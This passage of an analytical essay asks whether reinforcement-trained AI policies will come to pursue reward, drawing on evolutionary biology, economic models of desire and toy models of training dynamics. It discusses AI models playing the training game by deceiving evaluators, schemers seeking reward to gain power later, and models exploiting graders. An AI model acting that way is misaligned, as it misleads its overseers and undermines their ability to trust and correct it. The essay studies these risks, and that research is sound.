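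Pope goes further, arguing that if we understand why something happened in evolution, and the cause is absent from AI development, we should not cite evolution even as an illustration. In his example, a company's cars explode because it used landmines as hubcaps, and other car makers can learn only that they shouldn't do the same.

Pope's rule is sensible, but it does not refute the existence proof. He attributes the gap between human values and fitness to a brain that learns from its own reward signals and is lost when the organism dies. *E. coli* has no brain, and it does not represent fitness either. Two levels of learning may explain the gap in humans, but a system can lack a representation of its selection criterion without them.

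A further objection is that researchers no longer need broad analogies. Twenty years ago, nobody could observe how a capable AI system behaved outside its training conditions, so comparing training with evolution was a reasonable place to start. Researchers can now train a policy and test it in new conditions, and even a flawed experiment may reveal more about trained policies than a well-chosen example from biology.

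Defenders of the forecast also cannot rescue it by pointing to simpler organisms. None of *E. coli*, insects, birds and humans combines the capacity to represent fitness with a training process that acts directly on the system that would represent it. *E. coli* resembles a trained policy in that selection acts on it without a learning brain in between, and its asexual reproduction suits Grimmer's proof. But it is so simple that it could hardly represent fitness under any form of selection, so it is poor evidence about a network with billions of weights. Humans can represent fitness, but lifetime learning and culture separate genes from behaviour more in humans than in any other species. Insects and birds lie somewhere in between.

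## The view that capable policies will tend to pursue reward

Unlike any organism, a capable language model may both be able to represent its selection criterion and be trained directly. Some researchers accept that training need not make such a model pursue reward, but think it often will, because on a large and varied set of tasks a policy that works out what earns reward should outscore one that doesn't.

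### Playing the training game

Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), imagines a company called Magma that trains a model called Alex on tasks ranging from software to novel-writing. Human evaluators provide much of the reward. By the end of training Alex has what Cotra calls situational awareness, which covers the fact that it is a machine-learning model, where its reward comes from and which mistakes its evaluators tend to make. She thinks Magma could hardly prevent this, because the company wants Alex to do machine-learning research and to understand the people it works for.

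When evaluators are wrong, a true answer can get less reward than the answer they expect. Cotra gives the example of the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would get more reward by keeping quiet. She says a policy "plays the training game" if it makes its behaviour look as good as possible to its evaluators and knowingly disregards their intentions whenever these conflict with reward.

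Magma could hire more careful evaluators or set traps for Alex, but Cotra argues that this would only change what Alex has to do to get reward. Honest work can earn as much reward as playing the training game only if training never rewards dishonesty that Alex could spot. Even then, the two strategies earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor either. One reply is that by the time a model can reason about evaluators, its earlier habits already earn nearly all the available reward, so the reasoning can add little. Cotra expects plenty of reward to remain, since a model can make its work look more thorough or its manner more thoughtful, much as a barista can earn more tips by being charming.

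Her prediction assumes that the company takes only basic precautions. It also concerns Alex's strategy more than its motives, because Alex might value reward itself or seek it as a means to something else. Joe Carlsmith distinguished these motives in *Scheming AIs* (2023). His "training-gamers" understand the process that trains them and aim at the reward for the current episode, the stretch of activity that a single reward covers. Some seek this reward for its own sake, while others, whom he calls schemers, seek it to gain power later for themselves or other AIs.

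Carlsmith gives one argument for expecting schemers that resembles Hubinger and colleagues' counting of objectives. Power helps with a very wide variety of goals, so a model with any of them would have reason to scheme and hence do well in training. The goals that produce good results without scheming are much more specific. But Carlsmith also points out that schemers have to spend time on extra reasoning that other models can skip.

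### Selection among motives

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research proposed the behavioural selection model in 2025. It treats motives and habits of reasoning as variants that compete inside one network. A motive or habit gains influence when it produces an action that earns reward, because training strengthens whatever contributed to the action. If the developers then deploy the model, that motive or habit influences the work the model does for users.

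Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, which Mallen wrote in January 2026, calls a pattern fit when its actions tend to bring it influence over the deployed model. (The word comes from biology, with influence on later behaviour in place of descendants.) Mallen describes three kinds of motive that could be about as fit as possible:

- Fitness-seekers aim at influence in deployment, or at something shortly before it in the chain, such as reward.
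- Schemers aim at something that influence in deployment would bring them.
- Kludges are mixtures of narrower motives, perhaps a liking for tidy code and another for polite conversation, that together produce the fittest behaviour.

All three would do almost equally well in training, so which one emerges depends on how readily networks form each kind. Turner's argument also left that question open.

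Mallen suggests that fitness-seekers might have an advantage because training can strengthen an aim that applies everywhere on every task, whereas it can strengthen a liking for tidy code only when the model writes code. Schemers also have a single general aim, but they need an additional thought like "pursue reward only as long as it serves my real goal". Because this thought never changes what the model does in training, it might weaken and disappear, leaving a model that just pursues reward.

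Mallen considers fitness-seekers plausible but far from certain. Developers can make other motives equally fit, for example by inoculation prompting, in which they instruct the model during training to exploit the grader. Exploiting the grader then counts as following instructions, so a model motivated to follow instructions can earn about as much reward as one motivated to get reward.

### Reward, return and deployment

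If the argument works for reward, it works for other aims that lie close to reward in the chain. One is the return on a single action. Policy-gradient training does not always strengthen an action in proportion to the reward for the whole episode. In the basic version with several rewards, it uses the sum of the rewards that come after the action, with later ones discounted:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

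Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Language models commonly get one reward at the end of an answer. If γ is 1, every action in that answer has the same return, so a model that pursues only the return on its present action behaves exactly like one that pursues reward over the whole episode.

A third aim is to be the model, or the part of a model, that developers end up using. Because of how some algorithms work, this aim can favour different actions from maximising return. PPO limits how far one update can change an action's probability, usually to about 20%. Suppose this limit takes effect once a return is 1 above average, so that higher returns strengthen the action no further. An action with a 10% chance of a return 10 above average, and otherwise an average return, has an expected gain of 1 but gets only 0.1 units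 of strengthening on average. An action that is sure to return 0.8 above average gets 0.8 units. Training would therefore favour a model that chose the second action to gain future influence over one that chose the first for its higher expected return.

These aims nearly always agree during training, so telling them apart takes a dissociation test. Mallen describes one, which he calls an honest test. Developers sincerely offer a model full control of its own training inside a sealed-off system. A model that cares only about its current reward should set the reward to the maximum, even though the developers will probably then decide not to deploy it. A model that wants to be deployed should leave the reward alone, as should a schemer or a model that just does what its developers want, so the test can expose only some of the models that developers would worry about. A model may also not believe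 the offer. Telling the aims apart is already a practical problem. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes versions of OpenAI's o3 that followed hints about reward more often as training went on, and researchers discussing it disagreed over whether anyone could tell which aim explained the change.

The prediction is therefore only that capable policies will pursue something in the chain from the score to deployment, and there is no particular reason to expect that it will be reward. Some of these aims would only loosely satisfy the strict definition of representing the criterion. For example, a model can try to do well by the training criteria, as it understands them, without having any idea of the number that multiplies its updates.

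It is also unclear what such a model does once nobody is giving it reward. Mallen thinks it may keep acting as though it were still in training. During training, a model that always acts this way has a slight advantage over one that makes less effort whenever it wrongly judges that training has ended.

### Counting environments

Turner had also noticed that training could strengthen a general aim on every task, and *Physics of RL* (2026) is an attempt to work out when this matters. Its author, who had earlier worked on a study of training models against scheming, asks when a model will come to reason about reward habitually instead of learning each task in its own right. In one training environment, the expected reward is

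J = p·s_r + (1 − p)·s_l

- p is the probability that the model reasons about reward in a given attempt.
- s_r is its average reward when it does.
- s_l, the local skill, is its average reward when it doesn't.

Each of the three depends on one parameter through the same S-shaped function as in the earlier example with a single logit, and z is the parameter for p. Training moves each parameter in proportion to its effect on J. With all learning rates equal to 1, the pushes on z and on the parameter for local skill are

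push on z = p(1 − p)(s_r − s_l)

push on local skill = (1 − p)·s_l(1 − s_l)

Suppose, for illustration, that the model reasons about reward in 1% of attempts, and that this raises its score from 0.3 to 0.6. The push on z is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.3, or about 0.003, while the push on local skill is 0.99 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 0.21. Reasoning about reward works twice as well, but the model does it so rarely that training mostly improves what the model does the rest of the time. Under the equations, local skill catches up with s_r when p has risen only from 1.00% to 1.01%. After that, reasoning about reward lowers the score, so training makes it rarer.

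Now suppose we train the model on 100 such environments at once, and that its tendency to reason about reward transfers fully between them but local skills don't transfer at all. The push on z is then 100 times as large, about 0.30, and the push on each local skill is still 0.21.

The larger push does not by itself determine the outcome, because the parameters have to rise by different amounts. z has to rise by 4.6 before the model reasons about reward half the time, whereas a local skill's parameter has to rise by only 1.25 to reach 0.6. If skill at reasoning about reward does not transfer between environments either, p climbs to about 5% in this example before the local skills catch up, and then it falls. With 200 environments, p passes one half before they catch up. The model then seldom practises its local skills, and reasoning about reward becomes permanently dominant. If skill at reasoning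 about reward transfers fully as well, 100 environments are enough for this to happen.

*Physics of RL* uses the term "critical diversity" for the number of environments at which the outcome changes. This number is higher when reasoning about reward is rarer at the start. In the example without skill transfer, it lies between 100 and 200 if p starts at 1%, and between 1,000 and 2,000 if p starts at 0.1%. The essay finds a similar pattern, and plotting both quantities on logarithmic scales gives a nearly straight line. Reasoning about reward can also win without an initial advantage if the model improves at it faster than at the local skills.

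The model achieves this simplicity by assuming a good deal:

- Every attempt either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't, with nothing in between.
- Each tendency or skill has a single parameter in each environment.
- The model could reach a perfect score in either way.
- Getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help the model when it does think about reward.
- Effects from different environments simply add up.
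- Training covers all the environments at the same time.
- Reasoning about reward costs nothing.

*Physics of RL* describes several of these assumptions as unrealistic. The fourth is especially hard to believe, because a model that has learned to program will surely program better if it also thinks about the grader. Dropping that assumption would favor reward-seeking. The essay also reports simulations with environments that differ in difficulty and in how similar they are to one another. More diversity still led to more reasoning about reward, provided the reasoning was useful on average and transferred at least as well as the local skills. The equations don't show whether those two conditions hold. The essay proposes measuring them in small language models, where researchers could set the starting values themselves. According to the essay, existing training runs would be hopelessly difficult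 to analyse this way.

### The motive that starts ahead

A different toy model, in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* (2026) by the AI safety research group Geodesic, gives more weight to where training begins. It describes a network with several possible motives, each with some probability of guiding an attempt. Training updates each motive by its probability multiplied by its advantage, which is how much more reward the motive earns than the current average.

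Suppose a model tries to do the task properly in 30% of attempts, tries to get reward in 10%, and fails in the other 60%. Both motives always earn 1 and failures earn 0, so the average is 0.4 and each motive has an advantage of 0.6. The update to the first motive is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and the update to the second is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. With a learning rate of 1, the ratio between them grows from 3 to about 3.4 in one step, even though they earn the same reward. Geodesic proves that in an idealised version of this process the ratio never stops growing. When training uses small random samples, luck in the first few steps can put either motive ahead.

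When both motives exist in one network and earn equal reward, training increases the share of whichever was more common at the start, whereas equal rewards left the odds unchanged in the earlier argument about two separate policies. For a language model, the starting mix depends on pretraining, which can include a lot of text about graders and rewards.

A lead of this kind protects the intended motive only up to a point. Geodesic also considers a model that can solve 80% of its tasks properly, while exploiting the grader always works. Suppose it starts by working properly in 30% of attempts, exploiting in 5% and failing in the rest. The average reward is 0.29, and the updates are 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.153 for proper work and 0.05 × 0.71 = 0.036 for exploits, so proper work grows faster at first. But once proper work makes up 95% of attempts, exploits 4% and failures 1%, the average reward is 0.8.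 Proper work then has no advantage, while exploits have an advantage of 0.2 and keep growing. In the idealised model exploits always dominate eventually, so the result depends on when the developers stop training.

This is close to Cotra's claim that a few mistakes by evaluators are enough, but it allows that a model might finish training before those mistakes have much effect. Geodesic's model has only one task, however, and the group lists training on many tasks as a question for later work. The model therefore can't show whether a general aim that starts well behind would overtake many local ones, which is the case *Physics of RL* addresses.

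### Evolution built planners

Evolution also provides an argument for this view. Turner's case rests partly on the simplicity of policy-gradient training, which does not plan how to get more reward. Natural selection is at least as simple. It cannot look ahead or model the world, but it produced people, who do both when they try to win at Go. So a policy may plan for reward even if the algorithm that trained it does not.

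Reinforcement learning can do something similar on a small scale. For example, a network with no memory and no information about past rewards might choose between two levers, the left of which gives reward far more often. REINFORCE trains the network to pull the left lever. If an experimenter then stops training and swaps the levers' reward rates, the network keeps pulling the left one indefinitely.

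Now suppose the network has a memory and receives each payout as an input, and the experimenter swaps the levers from time to time throughout training. The highest-earning policy detects these swaps. Say the good lever pays 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and the payouts so far imply odds of 99 to 1 that the good lever is on the left. Each failure on the left divides these odds by four, so they are about 1.5 to 1 after three failures and about 0.4 to 1 after four. A well-trained network will switch to the right lever at about this point, even after its weights have stopped changing. REINFORCE has therefore produced a network that behaves as though it calculates the odds, although REINFORCE itself never calculated them.

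This network comes much closer to representing reward than the car that steered by a lamp. Its internal state tracks which lever gives reward and guides its choices when the levers swap. But the network follows a number in its input. If the experimenter fed it a 1 after every pull of a lever that earned nothing, it would keep pulling that lever. The displayed payout is therefore still a proxy for reward, though an extremely good one.

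But people mostly plan for ends other than fitness. Evolved planners are therefore good evidence that simple training can produce more than simple habits, but no evidence that trained planners will plan for reward. To support that claim, defenders of this view have to return to their arguments about graders' mistakes and the advantage of a single aim over many. They can add that the network that pulled levers had to observe its payouts to do well, whereas human ancestors had nothing comparable to observe.

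### What thinking about reward costs

The simplest version of the argument in *Physics of RL* assumes that thinking about reward takes up none of a model's capacity. A commenter on the essay objected that every skill takes up some capacity, which could work for or against thinking about reward. If thinking about reward replaces a thousand separate skills, it saves capacity and should come to dominate even if it starts at a very low level. If it works only on top of those skills, it takes up extra capacity that would be better used to improve them.

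The result in the example can reverse if thinking about reward lowers the score even slightly in most environments. Suppose it raises the score by 0.3 in 10 of the 100 environments, where the instructions are vague and it helps to consider what the grader would score highly. In the other 90, it wastes a little effort and lowers the score by 0.05. The gains add up to 3 and the losses to 4.5, so the push on the shared tendency is 0.01 × 0.99 × (3 − 4.5), or about −0.015. Training now discourages the model from thinking about reward, even though doing so helps a lot in 10 environments. If the model can learn to recognise those environments, it may think about reward only there, a possibility that Højmark and colleagues also allow for.

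A related objection is that the aim "do what scores well" gives very little guidance on how to prove a theorem or write a sonnet. This weakens the argument that training might favor a general aim because one short rule is simpler than a thousand long ones. Suppose it takes 200 bits of a network's capacity to represent the grader. If that representation saves 2 bits on each task, because graders share tastes in length and format, the savings equal the 200 bits after 100 tasks. But it saves nothing on tasks whose own instructions already make clear what counts as success, so a network trained only on such tasks would never recover the 200 bits.

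Reward-seeking also competes with other traits that are useful across many tasks. Another reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic helps with physics, accounting and cooking, though it is unrelated to reward. Reading instructions carefully, checking one's work and breaking a problem into parts are useful on nearly every task. The toy model compares reasoning about reward only with habits that each work in one environment, so it understates how well the alternatives can do. A model that carefully works out what the user is asking for has an aim just as general as reward-seeking, and it would earn less reward only where the grader rewards something other than what the user asked for.

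Mallen's reason for expecting schemers' extra thoughts to gradually disappear can also count against explicit thoughts about reward. If a model has learned through long practice what a familiar grader likes, it no longer needs to think about the grader to get full marks. Mallen accepts that a fitness-seeker could store most of its reasoning in this form, and requires only that it act as though it wanted return in new situations. On familiar tasks, such a model would be indistinguishable from a kludge of habits. The two would differ if the grader's preferences changed and the model learned of the change before receiving any reward under the new preferences. A fitness-seeker should adjust at once, while a kludge would behave as before until further training changed it.

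## Whether fitness or reward can be known to the system being shaped

A model can adjust to a new grader before earning any reward under it only if it can learn about the grader some other way. Animals have almost no way to learn about their own fitness. If that is why they do not represent it, they are weak evidence about models that can learn what their graders reward.

### What one life can reveal

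Suppose that 50% of the animals that nest in hedges survive the year, compared with 52% of those that nest in trees. A biologist who wants to detect this difference compares two groups, accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm and requiring an 80% chance of noticing a real difference. Each group then needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.52 × 0.48)/0.02²

or about 9,800 lives. (The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.) An animal has one life, and if it chooses badly it may not be there to learn from the result.

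Animals do not need scientific standards of proof. An animal could watch one neighbour in a tree and one in a hedge, copy whichever survived, and choose at random if both had the same fate. It would then pick trees 51% of the time. To be right 80% of the time, it would have to watch about 885 neighbours of each kind. Even a much bigger difference in survival would not help enough. If survival in trees were 70%, the biologist would still need about 90 animals in each group.

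Natural selection acts on the combined outcomes of these lives, so the animals can inherit a liking for trees although none of them ever compared survival rates. If a gene inclines its carriers towards trees and they are otherwise like the rest, their relative fitness is 0.52/0.50, or 1.04. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by 4% per generation, which in an asexual population takes the gene from 1% to 99% in about 234 generations.

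Offspring are easier to observe than one's own death, but an individual has too few of them to learn from reliably. Robson and Robalino (2025) give an example in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*. Option A brings two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and option B has these probabilities reversed. An individual tries each option once and commits to the one that brought more offspring, choosing at random after a tie. It commits to B, the worse option, a third of the time. It averages 14/9 offspring after committing, while an individual born preferring A averages 5/3. The lineage born preferring A gains about 7% on the other each generation, so its relative size roughly quadruples in 20 generations.

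Some mistakes also kill an organism before it can learn from them. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask why many people fear snakes but few fear mushrooms. In their example, each crossing of a snake-infested swamp carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite and otherwise gives no sign of danger. Eating a poisonous mushroom kills 2 times in 1,000 and otherwise makes the eater sick. The mushroom is more dangerous per encounter, but almost everyone who eats one survives and learns to stop. Someone who crosses the swamp 1,000 times has a 63% chance of dying there, and until the fatal bite every crossing seemed to show that the swamp was safe. An inborn fear is therefore most useful where experience gives no warning.

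If an animal has no means of estimating its fitness, its failure to represent fitness is not evidence about how often selection produces a representation of its criterion where one would be useful. We would expect the same failure whether selection usually produces such a representation or seldom does.

The calculations show that an animal cannot learn its fitness by observing outcomes, but it might still inherit an estimate of its fitness built from many cues. Cabanac thought pleasure might be such an estimate.

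### Who has which information

Several economists have asked why people want food and sex for their own sake, and not only as a means to having descendants. Arthur Robson compares evolution to the owner of a firm who cannot watch the manager. The manager knows the daily business better, so the owner sets the terms of pay and leaves the daily decisions to the manager. Similarly, a long evolutionary history has shaped which foods people like, but only a living person can find out where those foods are this week.

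*Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson, 2001) makes this precise with a two-armed bandit, which is a choice between two slot machines with unknown payouts. Here the payouts are amounts of consumption, and each amount leads to offspring at a certain expected rate. An individual who values each amount according to that rate can adapt quickly to any payouts by following a simple rule of thumb, without beliefs about probabilities. Robson also proves conversely that any rule that does as well as possible for all payouts must lead to choices that look as if they came from valuing consumption this way.

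Real animals can be good at such problems. *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (Robson, 2001), a survey, describes an experiment in which great tits chose between two food sources with unknown chances of success. The birds came within 5% of the highest payoff any strategy could have achieved.

The individual in Robson's model values consumption exactly in line with its effect on fitness, but by the strict definition it has a very good set of proxies for fitness, not a representation of it. Its values are fixed at birth, so if a new parasite made one of the foods cause infertility, the individual would go on valuing that food as before.

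Robson's survey compares these values to the scores in Deep Blue, IBM's chess program. The program could not follow every line of play to checkmate, so it looked a limited number of moves ahead and added up scores for the remaining pieces and their positions. Such scores can come from analysing many complete games, and they let a program play well without calculating how each move affects the result. Values also take fewer instructions than rules, since a creature choosing between any two of 100 foods would need 4,950 rules to cover every pair but only 100 values to rank them all.

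In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, Jack Vromen argues that Robson's evolutionary scenarios ignore relevant ideas from other work on evolution, and that including them gives a somewhat different picture of human behaviour. One alternative is that evolution produced a collection of quick rules for particular problems. The beetles that tried to mate with bottles fit this alternative better than they fit any general scheme for valuing consumption.

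### When a desire for descendants would be enough

Samuelson and Swinkels work out when evolution favors adding desires for things like food. An individual accepts or rejects an option, such as going after food, and survives to reproduce with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects. These probabilities vary between situations, and the individual has only an impression of each. It uses the same rule to turn every impression into an estimate, and its estimate of p − q is δ.

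Surviving to reproduce is worth 1 to the individual, failing to do so is worth 0, and eating is worth y in itself. The individual accepts whenever

y + δ > 0

If y is zero, it eats only because it thinks eating will help it survive. If y is positive, it also likes food.

A small rise in y changes behaviour only in cases where the individual was almost indifferent. If eating is on average the better choice in those cases, the rise increases fitness. If eating is the worse choice, the rise decreases it. The best y is therefore the one that makes the true benefit of eating average zero whenever the individual is indifferent:

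E(p − q | δ = −y) = 0

Here E(p − q | δ = −y) is the average true value of p − q across the situations in which the individual's estimate is −y. A desire for descendants alone is best only if this average is zero when y is zero, which means that the two options must be equally good on average when the individual thinks they are equally good.

In one of their examples, p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the individual perceives it perfectly. The value of q is always 1/3, but the individual's impression of it is pure noise, also spread evenly from 0 to 1. When the individual estimates the difference as t, the true difference averages 1/6 + t/2, at least for t near zero. At t = 0 the true difference averages 1/6 in favour of eating, so the individual eats too rarely. The average reaches zero at t = −1/3, so the best y is 1/3.

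Suppose p is 0.4 and the individual's impression of q is 0.6. Without a liking for food, it stays at home and survives with probability 0.33. With y = 1/3, eating is worth 0.73 to it, so it goes after the food and survives with probability 0.4. The table shows survival rates averaged over all situations.

| The individual's desires and knowledge | Chance of surviving to reproduce |
|---|---|
| Wants only to survive and reproduce (y = 0) | 0.500 |
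| Also likes food (y = 1/3) | 0.525 |
| Likes food so much that it always eats (y = 1) | 0.500 |
| Wants only to survive and reproduce, and knows q | 0.556 |

A moderate liking for food helps, but knowing the true value of q helps more than twice as much. Evolution could in principle have supplied that knowledge, but Samuelson and Swinkels argue that this is much harder than adjusting a taste. If some people like carrots slightly more than others, selection can favour whichever strength of liking works best, however complicated the effects of carrots on the body. An inborn understanding of vitamin A would require many more things to be right at once. They note that a basic grammar fits into a couple of dozen pages, whereas even our rudimentary knowledge of nutrition fills thousands.

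In this model, the strength of a desire depends on what the individual fails to understand as well as on how valuable the action is. Someone who likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it needs no separate desire to court. A desire should be very strong where the individual's own judgement is nearly worthless. Suppose the true benefit of an action averages 0.1 + bt when the individual estimates it as t. The best strength for the desire, y, is then 0.1/b. If b is 0.5, y is 0.2. If b is 0.05, the estimate is only weakly related to the true benefit and y is 2. The individual then always takes the action, because no estimate can be low enough to outweigh the desire. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why people cannot go without blinking for more than a few seconds.

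The model explains why evolution would add a taste for food, but not why beetles lack any desire for descendants, because its individuals already want to survive and reproduce and would do worse without that desire. The same is true of *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012), in which the best desires can take the form of a desire for offspring plus an extra value placed on certain actions. To explain the beetles, one has to add that they cannot form useful beliefs about their chances of reproducing, so a desire to reproduce would not help them choose.

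Rayo and Robson also describe two extremes at which the problem disappears. If an individual knew everything relevant from its evolutionary history and about its own surroundings, wanting only offspring would always lead it to the best choice. If its desires could instead depend on every detail of its surroundings, it could simply want the right action in each situation without understanding why. They consider both extremes unrealistic for people. For example, knowing about their own immune system and a potential mate's would help people choose a partner, but they are not born with this knowledge. Some evidence suggests that people instead find that mates with compatible immune systems smell better.

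The first extreme supports the expectation that capable policies will pursue reward, since it suggests that the more a system understands about what leads to reward, the less it needs other desires. The second extreme counts against treating that expectation as a prediction, because a policy that has learned the right response to every training task gets as much reward as one that pursues reward, and a large network can store a great many responses.

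### A reward that beats fitness

In the economists' models, individuals need other desires because they are badly informed about fitness. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, used simulations to show that a learner can benefit from such desires even if it can see its fitness going up. They gave simulated animals an internal reward signal and searched for the signal that led to the highest fitness. Here fitness is the selection criterion, and "reward" means something more like pleasure, which drives learning within one lifetime.

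Each animal lived on a grid of 36 squares, divided by walls into four rooms. Food was in one corner and water in another, and which corners varied between animals. Eating stopped the animal being hungry for one time step and added one point of fitness. Drinking added no fitness, but a thirsty animal could not eat. After drinking, it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The animal learned by Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate of the future reward from each action in each situation and corrects it after every step.

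Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward signals, each of which gave a value to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The most successful signal was this one:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

An animal with this signal gained more fitness over its 75,000 steps than any animal whose reward depended only on whether its fitness had just increased. Every signal that beat the best fitness-based one made being hungry and thirsty worse than being only hungry. The best difference was 0.04, with a reward of −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being only hungry. Signals that rewarded relief from thirst too strongly did badly because the animals drank when they should have been eating.

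The penalty helps because Q-learning passes value back only one step at a time. If an animal gets reward only for eating, and the food is five moves from the water, drinking gets no credit for the meal until the seventh successful trip at the earliest. On about two trips in five, the animal also becomes thirsty again before it reaches the food. With the penalty, drinking improves the animal's reward immediately. An animal that lived forever could learn the value of water from food rewards alone, but these animals had limited lives.

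In a second experiment, food was inside two boxes. A closed box normally held food, and the animal had to open it and eat in the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 of the animal's 20,000 steps, so nothing it did then could raise its fitness. The best of 54,000 reward signals gave slightly more reward for opening a box than for leaving it shut. Animals with this signal spent the first half of their lives opening boxes for no benefit, but they began to eat at nearly their full rate as soon as food appeared. Animals with a fitness-based reward had to start learning about boxes at that point.

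These results strengthen the case that organisms benefit from proxies for fitness. The simulated animals could observe each gain in fitness, which real animals cannot, and they still did better with a signal that also responded to something else. This advantage comes from the learner's limits, so it might shrink or disappear in a system that could work out that water helps it get food.

The simulations also treat fitness as much simpler than it is. In *An evolutionary model of reinforcer value*, Borgstede criticises a later version of this work for using food intake as fitness, since the effect of food on fitness depends on an animal's circumstances and its species' life cycle. He adds that the results come from particular numerical simulations and do not prove anything general. His own model defines the value of spending more time on an activity as its expected marginal effect on fitness.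 Even then, he says, biologists have no generally accepted way to measure fitness, and many studies use proxies such as the number of descendants. Tits also use proxies, which is unsurprising given that biologists with years of records need them.

### Concepts that genes cannot reach

Even if a brain could form an accurate idea of fitness, genes would have difficulty making the animal desire it. Turner argued in another 2022 essay that genes cannot easily attach a desire to a concept the brain has to learn. He concluded that genes must shape most human values indirectly, through simpler signals and the learning that follows from them.

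Sweet taste begins in receptors on the tongue, which connect to the brain by similar routes in everyone, so genes can guide the growth of a connection from there to the circuits that reinforce behaviour. A concept such as "grandchildren" forms through experience, and the pattern of nerve cells that carries it presumably differs from one person to the next. The genes in a fertilised egg cannot contain the location of a pattern that does not yet exist, which makes it hard for them to connect the concept to the same circuits. A larger genome would not solve this problem, because the missing information is about how one particular brain will develop.

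Genes can still direct behavior toward a learned concept if some simple event reliably marks the right one. Ducklings follow a conspicuous moving object they see soon after hatching, which is normally their mother. Their genes need only contain the equivalent of "stay near whatever you saw moving at that time", and the ducklings learn what that object looks like. Long-tailed tits learn their family's calls in a similar way.

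Fitness has no comparable marker, because it is an expected value over many lives and an animal can't see, hear or smell it at any moment. Birth marks offspring fairly well, and many animals become attached to their young afterward. But the number of births is not the same as fitness, and caring about one's young is different from caring about how many more one could have.

People formed the scientific concept of fitness only recently. Robson's survey recounts how Charles Darwin drew on Thomas Malthus's work on population for his idea of natural selection, which he published in *The Origin of Species* in 1859. That was less than seven generations ago, at 25 years each. Suppose that in 1859 one person in a hundred had a gene that would make them pursue fitness once they had heard of it, and that this raised their fitness by 4%. About 1.3% of people would have the gene now.

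Selection has not had time to make people pursue fitness as such, because the concept of fitness is recent. This is a weaker explanation of why people do not pursue the nearest everyday equivalent, having as many surviving descendants as possible, because they have understood parents, children and grandchildren for a very long time. Many have cared about their family line, as Cannell pointed out, but few have put it above everything else.

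### A policy that starts from nothing and one that has read about graders

Policies differ greatly in what they can know about reward. A game-playing network trained from random weights is at one extreme. It receives the screen image and chooses a move. Unless the game displays a score, its input may contain no sign that reward exists. The agent that learned to run right and ignore the coin was in much the same position as a beetle, with no concept of reward when training began and little opportunity to form one.

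Unlike organisms that evolved with no concept of fitness, language models can learn about reward before they are trained on it. Their pretraining data includes textbooks on reinforcement learning, marked exams, programmers' discussions of tests and articles about how companies train chatbots, so a model may start reward training with concepts of graders, scores and cheating. It can also find evidence about a particular grader while it works. The instructions may include marking criteria, and on programming tasks the model can often run tests and see how many its code passes.

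A training process commonly scores an answer after the model has finished it, so the model cannot use that score to improve the same answer. Passing the visible tests is only a proxy for reward, because hidden tests may determine the reward. But unlike a rat, which cannot reason about its fitness, a model that understands how grading works can guess that there are hidden tests and what they check. OpenAI's o3, for example, has written about its graders in its reasoning.

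Turner's 2022 argument largely left out pretraining. His essay mentioned that starting from a pretrained language model would change the initial computations, but he had not yet tried to analyse how. He considered why a robot in early training would not think "if putting trash away leads to reward, do it" and have that thought strengthened. He answered by asking why a robot in a blue room would not come to focus on the wall being blue. Neither thought seemed likely to occur in the first place. In the 2025 note, he wrote that he had not understood that pretraining would make thoughts about reward possible early on, and that training on human feedback may well reinforce them. He now considers it a question for experiments.

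His comparison still works for the game-playing network. Under the equations in *Physics of RL*, the push towards a rare habit of thought is proportional to how often it occurs. A thought that occurs in one attempt in a billion gets a push ten million times weaker than one that occurs in one attempt in a hundred. Pretraining can therefore determine whether reward strengthens a thought throughout training or practically never.

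The economic models help to show which parts of the explanation for organisms carry over to each kind of policy.

| Condition | Animals | Game policy trained from scratch | Pretrained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no concept of the criterion when shaping begins | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cannot observe the criterion in time to use it | Almost always | Often | Usually, but it may see tests or scores |
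| Misjudges what will satisfy the criterion | Yes | Yes, if it judges this at all | Sometimes |
| Is shaped by a process that changes tastes more easily than knowledge | Yes, according to Samuelson and Swinkels | No clear reason to think so | No clear reason to think so |

The game policy resembles an animal on the first two conditions, and a language model clearly differs on the first. Both differ from animals on the last condition. In the economists' model, evolution compensates for a mistaken belief by adding a desire, because it cannot easily correct the belief. Policy-gradient training changes all the weights together, whether they encode knowledge, desires or something in between.

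Suppose a model can either submit its code immediately or check it first. Checked code passes 88% of the time and unchecked code 80%, but the model thinks unchecked code passes 90% of the time. If it cares only about reward, it will not check, and its pass rate will be 8 percentage points lower than it could be. Training could give it a liking for checking that outweighs an expected loss of 2 percentage points in the pass rate, or it could lower its estimate for unchecked code to below 88%. Either change would make the model check its code, but the first would give it an aim besides reward, while the second would make it better at pursuing reward alone. Samuelson and Swinkels's argument predicts the first kind of change in animals but gives no reason to expect one over the other in a neural network.

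### Having the concept and being guided by it

Pretraining removes one obstacle to representing reward in the strict sense, since the model already has states that stand for graders and scores. But pretraining alone does not make those states guide the model's behavior. A language model also represents the rules of cricket, but that representation has no effect on most of the code it writes.

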